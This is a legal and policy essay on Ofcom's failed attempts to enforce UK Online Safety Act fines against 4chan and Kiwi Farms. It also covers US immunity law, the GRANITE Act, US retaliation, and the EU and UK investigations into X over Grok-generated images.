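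The law has an exception for commercial activity, which the companies invoked in their response of 29 December. They pointed out that Ofcom charges platforms fees. They also argued that only private parties can lawfully moderate speech in the US, so a foreign agency that does so is acting like a business. A weakness of this second argument is that almost anything a foreign censor did would count as commercial, because the US government isn't allowed to do it. Ofcom replied on 16 January 2026 that it investigates and punishes violations, which businesses don't do.

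In *The Ofcom Files*, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, makes a better complaint about consistency, observing that Ofcom treated American law as irrelevant when 4chan relied on it, then claimed immunity under American law for itself. The two positions are compatible, though taking both does look opportunistic. Immunity determines which court may judge Ofcom and doesn't affect whether British law applies to 4chan.

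Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026, holding that Ofcom had acted as a regulator and was immune. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports his view that the companies could defend themselves in an American court if Ofcom tried to collect its fines, but couldn't use one to attack Ofcom first. The judge didn't decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the Constitution or whether it could collect its fines in the US.

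*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge as noting that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and that they needn't enforce foreign penalties even if the Constitution permits them. These remarks don't bind another court, and Byrne says neither side had argued the point about penalties. Still, although Ofcom won the case, the remarks were a fairly clear warning against suing in American courts itself. By October Byrne considered the case over "for all practical purposes".

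### Does a foreign site owe British law anything?

Court Watch's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Sue the UK Over Its Age Verification Law* reports the companies' broadest claim, that British law doesn't apply to them because they have no operations in Britain. The best argument for this is practical, since people can open a website from almost anywhere. If every country could regulate every site its residents visited, a forum run by a few volunteers would have to follow nearly 200 legal systems. It would end up obeying the strictest one, and Americans would lose lawful speech because of a foreign parliament's vote.

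Ofcom's best evidence is 4chan's statement to advertisers that more than 7% of its users were British, its second-largest national audience. The court recorded this in a passage reproduced in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). 4chan has over 20 million monthly visitors, so about 1.4 million of them are British. A company that sells access to a British audience is in a weaker position than one whose site British people happen to find. Kiwi Farms also showed that a site can leave the British market without closing.

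The US doesn't follow the companies' principle itself. In 2006 its police arrested David Carruthers, the British chief executive of the bookmaker BetOnSports, as he changed planes in Texas. The company was listed in London and took bets from Americans online and by phone. Carruthers later received a prison sentence.

It therefore seems reasonable for Britain to apply its law to 4chan's dealings with British users, though the argument is weaker for a site that has made no effort to attract them. But 4chan is right that a duty under British law doesn't give Ofcom any power in Delaware. Carruthers went to prison because he landed in Texas, and 4chan's owners can avoid that risk by staying out of Britain.

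### How American courts treat foreign penalties

For about two centuries, American courts have refused to enforce criminal penalties imposed by other states or countries. In *Huntington v Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court explained that a judgment is penal if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public, but not if it compensates a private person for an injury. An Ofcom fine punishes a breach of a public duty and pays nothing to victims, so it is almost certainly penal under this test.

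This rule matters more for Ofcom than the First Amendment does, because an American court could consider British age checks constitutional and still decline to collect the £450,000.

A victim's claim for damages wouldn't face the same obstacle, but it might fail on free speech grounds. In *Matusevitch v Telnikoff* (1995), the case Judge Contreras cited, a federal court refused to enforce an English libel award of £240,000 because English law protected speech too weakly. Congress made this a general rule in the SPEECH Act of 2010. An American court can enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or if the defendant would also have lost in America. The Act covers only defamation, so it doesn't apply to a fine for missing age checks.

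The court's preference for letting a company challenge a foreign order as a defence to enforcement, rather than by suing first, also has a precedent. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia, with a penalty for each day of delay. Yahoo asked a Californian court to declare the order unenforceable and won at first. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2006, and some of the judges reasoned that nobody had tried to collect the penalty and probably nobody could. An American company may therefore be unable to get a foreign fine declared unenforceable, even if it can't be made to pay.

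Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, acknowledged to MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point at which "we won't be able to recover that money". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report that four of the sites Ofcom had fined had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged. Byrne called Dawes's evidence an admission of defeat. That is a fair description of collecting fines in the US, but the four sites blocked British users without help from an American court.

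### The bills in Congress

Judge Contreras noted that Congress could remove foreign governments' immunity. Two bills would do that. The better known is the GRANITE Act (H.R. 10174 in the House and S. 5478 in the Senate), and the other is the HOMEFRONT Act (H.R. 10309).

According to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026), the House version of the act would bar American courts from recognising or enforcing any foreign judgment, fine, order or demand that enforces a "foreign censorship law". An American who received one could sue the foreign authority, which would no longer be immune. The only remedy would be a declaration that the demand is unenforceable in the US.

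The bill would change less for Ofcom's fines than its supporters suggest, because the rule against enforcing foreign penalties already gives 4chan most of that protection. Mainly, Ofcom would have to choose between paying American lawyers to defend its demands and letting companies win by default. *GRANITE ACT* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish commentary, adds that the bill doesn't allow damages or the seizure of foreign assets. The bill also wouldn't protect the European subsidiaries through which large platforms operate, many of them in Ireland, including the one that provides X.

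A bill introduced in Wyoming in 2026 went much further, offering $1 million for each violation or 10% of the defendant's American revenue. According to Byrne, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms, so at $1 million each it could have faced claims of around $200 million. But a state probably can't take away Ofcom's immunity, which comes from federal law. R Street Institute, which supports the federal bill, worried that large fixed damages would attract opportunistic lawsuits.

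Supporters of GRANITE reasonably argue that small American publishers shouldn't need to hire lawyers because a foreign agency dislikes lawful speech. But it is hard to decide which foreign laws count as censorship. American law doesn't protect child sexual abuse material, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. A bill that treated every British rule about images as censorship would protect conduct that Congress has condemned.

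GRANITE was still only a proposal when Inserra (2026) made the case for it in *The GRANITE Act* on 18 November 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that hadn't passed by then.

### Retaliation

The American government can also act without a court or a new law. In January 2026, while British ministers were discussing whether Ofcom might block X over Grok's images, State Department official Sarah Rogers said that "nothing is off the table" if Ofcom did so. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, threatened legislation to sanction the prime minister.

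Brazil's experience shows that such threats can be serious. In July 2025 the US imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had suspended X, under a law meant for serious human rights abusers. It also raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%, partly because of Brazil's orders to American platforms. The prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro was another major reason for these measures, so nobody can say how far they were a response to the regulation of X. The US lifted the sanctions on Moraes that December.

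Retaliation can also conflict with American law. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked a State Department policy against supposed censorship. The judge thought a coalition of researchers would probably show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation.

Ofcom is independent of ministers and isn't responsible for trade policy under the Act, but British law may allow a public authority to give way to a foreign threat. In 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped a corruption investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop sharing counter-terrorism intelligence. The House of Lords ruled in 2008 that this was lawful because the director had honestly concluded that British lives were at risk. A threat of tariffs is much less serious. If Ofcom dropped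 a strong case because of one, other companies would learn to complain to the US government before complying.

### The EU's case against X

The European Commission has gone further against X than Ofcom has. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act. It made three findings, none of which required X to remove anyone's opinions: X's blue check marks misled users because anyone could buy one, its public record of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data.

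Musk and the American government treated the fine as censorship anyway. Musk called for the EU to be abolished, and X shut down the Commission's advertising account. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the decision an attack on the American people. Later that month the US trade office threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and four European campaigners from entering the United States. Choosing an uncontroversial breach evidently doesn't prevent retaliation, though it may make retaliation harder to defend.

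X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission fine, so a company normally has to pay or provide a bank guarantee while it waits. The Commission can also enforce its fines through the national courts of any member state, including Ireland, but Ofcom has no similar arrangement with those courts. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments has applied between the UK and the EU since July 2025, but it excludes administrative matters, so an Irish court probably wouldn't enforce an Ofcom fine under it.

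The Commission opened another case despite the pressure from Washington. On 8 January 2026 it ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and on 26 January it began a formal investigation. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, including the risk of sexualised images, before releasing them in the EU. It also extended an older investigation to cover X's use of Grok to recommend posts.

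The law sets no deadline for a decision. In the meantime, the Commission can order temporary measures or accept binding commitments from X. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Outsiders can't tell whether American pressure has made the Commission slower or more lenient.

### What a regulator can do

Ofcom can start by removing any argument about whether its notices were delivered. It could keep emailing them, which is enough under British law, and also send them by courier to the company's registered agent, which every Delaware company must appoint. The courier costs very little and proves that the company received them. For a prosecution, or any step that may need an American court, Ofcom should also use the treaty channels. These can take months and require help from an American government that may disapprove of the case, so Ofcom shouldn't wait for them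 before acting in Britain while harm is continuing.

The regulator can do more with a provider's assets and business partners in Britain than with a judgment nobody will enforce. Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, accepts that Britain has "the sovereign right" to block the site within its borders, and says 4chan has already planned for that. A court order against British payment firms or internet providers likewise needs no approval from an American judge, but it burdens those companies and lawful users.

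Ofcom doesn't seem to have planned much for providers that have no assets in Britain. In *Resources and costs enforcement action against 4chan*, a freedom of information response, Ofcom said it held no internal risk assessment or strategy document about collecting penalties from foreign companies without British assets. Writing a few pages on each provider's owners, bank accounts and suppliers would take some staff time, but could save years of trying to collect a penalty.

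Regulators can also act together. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom share information with certain foreign regulators, including the Commission and Australia's eSafety Commissioner. They could run the same tests on Grok in several countries to see whether X had fixed a fault everywhere or only where regulators had been checking. The Commission could then use its power to collect fines in Ireland while Ofcom concentrated on changes to the British service. Some American authorities might also help, since California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in January over the same images.

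Joint action may also reduce the risk of retaliation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a case is worth £30 million to a country and carries a 40% chance of retaliation costing £100 million. The expected cost is £40 million, so the country is better off doing nothing. If four countries act together and the home government can punish only one, each country's risk falls to 10% and its expected cost to £10 million. If the home government punishes all four, acting together gains them nothing. The American visa bans targeted people from three countries on the same day, so regulators shouldn't rely too heavily on joint action to protect them.

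Cooperation causes delay and suspicion. Each regulator has its own legal tests and confidentiality rules, and the slowest can hold up the rest. The House Judiciary Committee has already complained, in a report cited by the R Street Institute, of more than 100 closed-door meetings between European regulators and platforms. Regulators who coordinate should publish what they agreed and reach their decisions separately, or they will supply evidence for that complaint.

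Finally, Ofcom can limit its orders to what people in Britain see. In 2024, after a bishop was stabbed in a Sydney church, Australia's eSafety Commissioner tried to make X remove videos of the attack worldwide. X had hidden them from Australian visitors, but Australians could get around this with VPNs. The Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order, partly because it thought a worldwide ban went beyond the "reasonable" steps the law required, and the Commissioner dropped the case. An order limited to British users is easier to defend in court and does much less to restrict what Americans can read. But it helps victims less, because a woman's relatives in Canada could still see a photograph of her that Grok had altered.
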